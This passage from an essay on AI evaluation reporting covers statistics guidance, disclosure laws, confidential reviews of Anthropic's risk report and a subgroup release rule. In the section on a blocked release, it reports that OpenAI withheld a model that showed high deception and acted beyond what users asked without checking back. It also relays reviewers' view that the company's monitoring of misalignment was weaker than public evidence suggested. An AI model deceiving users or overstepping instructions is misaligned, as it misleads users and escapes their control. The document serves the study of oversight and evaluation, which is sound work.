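Guidance since STREAM has dealt largely with outside evaluators. AEF-1, a standard from a group of independent testing organisations, the AI Evaluator Forum, covers evaluators' working conditions, including their independence and access to the model. An evaluator can meet such conditions and still report only an overall score.

Government institutes have given more advice on statistics. In July 2026, ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including Singapore, Kenya, the EU and the United States, issued its *Best Practice* on automated evaluations. It recommends using confidence intervals, calculating how many questions a test needs, and checking AI graders against human judgements on a representative sample. It treats registering a study in advance as good practice. Evaluators should also measure the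 components of a capability separately, which would reveal the problem in the crucial technique example.

The document does not call for results to be broken down by language or type of user. It does not cover the interpretation of results or any tests of propensity, so it does not apply to forecasts of misbehaviour.

Evaluators often adjust their prompts to get the best performance from a model, and the network advises them to do this on different questions from those they use for the final result. This is sound advice, but it makes small subgroups harder to check. The network suggests keeping 20–30% of the questions for the final test as a starting point. A benchmark of 1,000 questions, divided equally between ten languages, would have only 20 to 30 final questions in each, and a model that failed 7% of the time would fail about one or two of them. The network adds that the absolute number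 of questions matters more than the percentage, so an evaluator who wants subgroup results should start from the number needed in each group.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion post from the same network (abbreviated AAIMES) on a Canadian government site, recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that scored 87% might be no better.

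The post also encourages evaluators to name the languages in their test data. A reader would then learn that a test included Portuguese, but not how well the model did in it. The network expects evaluators to provide enough information for readers to judge how far the results generalise. A strict reader could argue that this requires separate results for each language, but the post does not explicitly require them.

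### Who could enforce better reporting

A guideline needs someone to enforce it. Medical journals can reject an article that lacks a completed checklist, though the evidence on TRIPOD suggests that requiring one has changed little. Regulators and buyers have more influence because they can refuse the product itself.

HTI-1, a US federal rule published in 2024, requires companies that sell certified health records software to disclose information about the predictive tools they supply with it, including available measures of validity and fairness. This gives hospitals some help, but companies choose which measures to use, so the rule does not guarantee calibration results for each group. In December 2025 the US health department proposed dropping these disclosure requirements as part of a wider reduction in its software rules.

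No journal editor reviews a model report before publication, so the main candidates for enforcing reporting rules in AI are governments and large customers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the clinical idea of validation. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories send a model report to the EU's AI Office. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results also hold in real conditions.

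The code does not explicitly require calibration within subgroups. But if a company sells a model in 20 languages and tests it only in English, the AI Office could reasonably ask how the company knows its results hold in the other 19. The office would then have a basis for requesting subgroup results without a new law.

American state laws require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a transparency report with a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The report must list the languages the model supports, but need not give results for each one or compare forecasts with outcomes. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger the public, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

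New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Neither duty includes reporting subgroup or calibration results. Both laws mainly address catastrophes, which are too rare for a calibration check.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The audit duty does not itself require subgroup calibration, but if a developer's own framework promised to check its forecasts in each major language, auditors could inspect data that the company cannot publish and report whether it kept the promise. If the framework contained no such promise, auditors checking compliance with it would find nothing wrong.

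Large customers may be better placed than any of these authorities to demand subgroup results. A health service buying a chatbot for Spanish-speaking patients could require the developer to forecast the error rate for that use, then check a sample of real conversations. It would know its patients and have staff to judge the answers. Unlike a reader of a public model report, it could also refuse to pay for a model that made many more errors than forecast.

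### What a reviewer learns from confidential evidence

A published report may leave out the evidence that matters most. Two reviews of Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 show how this can affect an outside reviewer's judgement. One risk the report assesses is that Anthropic's models act against the company's intentions in high-stakes work. Anthropic published a redacted version and gave METR the internal one.

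In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training were effective. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

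A reader of the public version could therefore have reached the same conclusion for a worse reason. The reason matters for the next model because safety that depends on limited capabilities may disappear as capabilities grow, whereas effective monitoring might still work.

The second review concerned the risk that AI will greatly speed up AI research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report on this point. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

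The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but it presented an uncertain number near a threshold as definitely on one side of it. A confidence interval would have given readers a more accurate impression. After seeing the private evidence, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

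When a company can veto confidential reviews, outsiders cannot tell how many unfavourable ones remain unpublished. Anthropic had the right to veto or edit the October review. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after its feedback, none of which altered their conclusions.

METR had better terms for its November work, including the right to say whether its findings depended on evidence that Anthropic had removed, as they often did. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence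 that METR considers open to several readings.

Companies can disclose more than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

Timing was a more serious problem for the fifth premise. The review of research speed concerned the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but METR published its two reviews more than three months later, on 20 October and 5 November. The reviews could influence Anthropic's next decisions but not those it had already made about these models. A reviewer can also be involved while a report is still changing. Earlier, in March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and expected the company to update the public version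 to resemble the second.

### A release that internal tests stopped

A company's own staff can act sooner than an outside reviewer. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked for without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had also failed to follow instructions in internal tests.

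OpenAI had already delayed the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after internal tests in August, the company could not rule out that the model had reached its "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI expanded its testing, paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, and introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it.

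These decisions are good evidence that test results can reach people with the power to stop a launch, even when the delay is costly. They are weaker evidence that a company would act on an error in one subgroup, because the faults in these cases, deception and overstepping instructions, were general. An error confined to a small subgroup may hardly change the overall rate.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, except in one language that accounts for 2% of use, where the rate is 50. The overall rate is

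0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 50 = 10.8 per 100,000

If the company's limit were 20 per 100,000, the model would pass easily, although people using that language would encounter misbehaviour at two and a half times the limit.

Because OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody will learn whether the tests overestimated how often it would deceive users. If companies released only the models that passed, they would learn when tests had missed a problem but never when tests had raised a false alarm. A closely supervised release to a small group could provide some of the missing data when the possible harm is mild, but not when it is severe.

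### A release rule for subgroups

To make subgroup results count, a developer could set a limit for each important group before testing and compare it with the confidence interval for that group. The rule has three parts:

1. If the whole interval is below the limit, the group passes.
2. If the whole interval is above the limit, the developer fixes the problem or delays the release for that group.
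3. If the interval includes the limit, the developer collects more data.

In this invented example, the limit is 40 cases of misbehaviour per 100,000 replies:

| Language | Cases | Rate per 100,000 | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20 in 100,000 | 20 | 12 to 31 | Pass |
| Spanish | 40 in 40,000 | 100 | 71 to 136 | Fix or delay |
| Portuguese | 2 in 4,000 | 50 | 6 to 181 | More data |
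| Swahili | 0 in 1,000 | 0 | 0 to 369 | More data |

The Swahili result looks best but provides the weakest evidence. Even if no further cases appeared, the developer would need about 9,200 replies to bring the upper end of the interval below 40 per 100,000. If the true rate were 20 per 100,000, it would need about 40,000 replies, of which eight would be expected to be cases.

This rule checks whether the rate is acceptable, not whether the forecast is calibrated. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 that turns out to be 20 has an O/E ratio of 2, but both rates are below the limit. A forecast of 30 that turns out to be 45 has a ratio of only 1.5, but it would have led the developer to release a model that breaks the rule. The developer should therefore allow for the typical error of its past forecasts. If real rates have often been twice the forecast, a language would pass only when its whole interval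 is below 20.

A developer would earn credit under criterion 6(ii) of STREAM for stating such a rule in advance. Stating it early also prevents managers from relaxing the limit after they see which language failed.

### Dangerous details and trade secrets

Publishing subgroup results could help attackers. If a model report showed that safeguards against weapons advice failed five times as often in one language, people seeking such advice would know which language to use. A developer should not publish that result while the weakness remains.

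The people deciding on the launch and an independent reviewer need the full subgroup results, even when the developer withholds them from the public. The AAIMES Network suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. McCaslin and colleagues give full credit for information withheld from the public if an independent party confirms in the model report that it has received the information. For subgroup calibration, the reviewer could confirm that every language met the limit without naming the weakest one. The developer could publish the full table after fixing the problem.

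Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection. A developer can publish a table of O/E ratios without revealing how many customers it has in Brazil, which it may not want rivals to know. The width of an interval shows roughly how many cases of misbehaviour the sample contained, but the developer can choose the sample's size without regard to its market share. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment because the evidence could help rivals speed up their research, but that reason does not apply to error rates in Portuguese.

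Registered forecasts can also remain private at first. A developer could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the forecast file. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the code to confirm that the file hasn't changed. However, a developer could register several sets of forecasts and reveal only the most accurate. Giving the file to a reviewer who accepts only one version would prevent this.

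### Short schedules and box-ticking

A long list of subgroups would add to the time pressure on developers' testing staff. But once a developer has chosen the languages, written the grading instructions and recruited native speakers, it can reuse them for the next model. The slowest step is checking the grader in each language, which staff also have to repeat when a new model writes in a noticeably different way.

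Staged release can relieve some of the pressure. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI reserved the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. This limits misuse, but the first organisations are not a random sample of later users, and a few days may be too short to grade enough conversations in less common languages. To check subgroup calibration, OpenAI would have to include ordinary users of each language in the first stage and wait for the results before starting the second.

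The objection that developers will merely tick boxes is better supported, since TRIPOD checklists have not ensured complete reporting in medicine. The AAIMES Network warns that overly rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent superficial compliance by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key. Reed and colleagues' scores show that outsiders can apply such questions, though the scorers had to settle some disagreements by majority vote.

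A requirement to forecast a rate for each subgroup is harder to satisfy with empty wording, because later outcomes can contradict the forecast. If a developer predicts 20 cases per 100,000 in Portuguese and an auditor finds 60, careful reporting can't hide the error. A developer could still protect itself by forecasting rates that are far too high, so that its results always seem better than expected. An auditor should therefore also treat an O/E ratio of 0.3 as a calibration failure, even though users were safer than the developer predicted.
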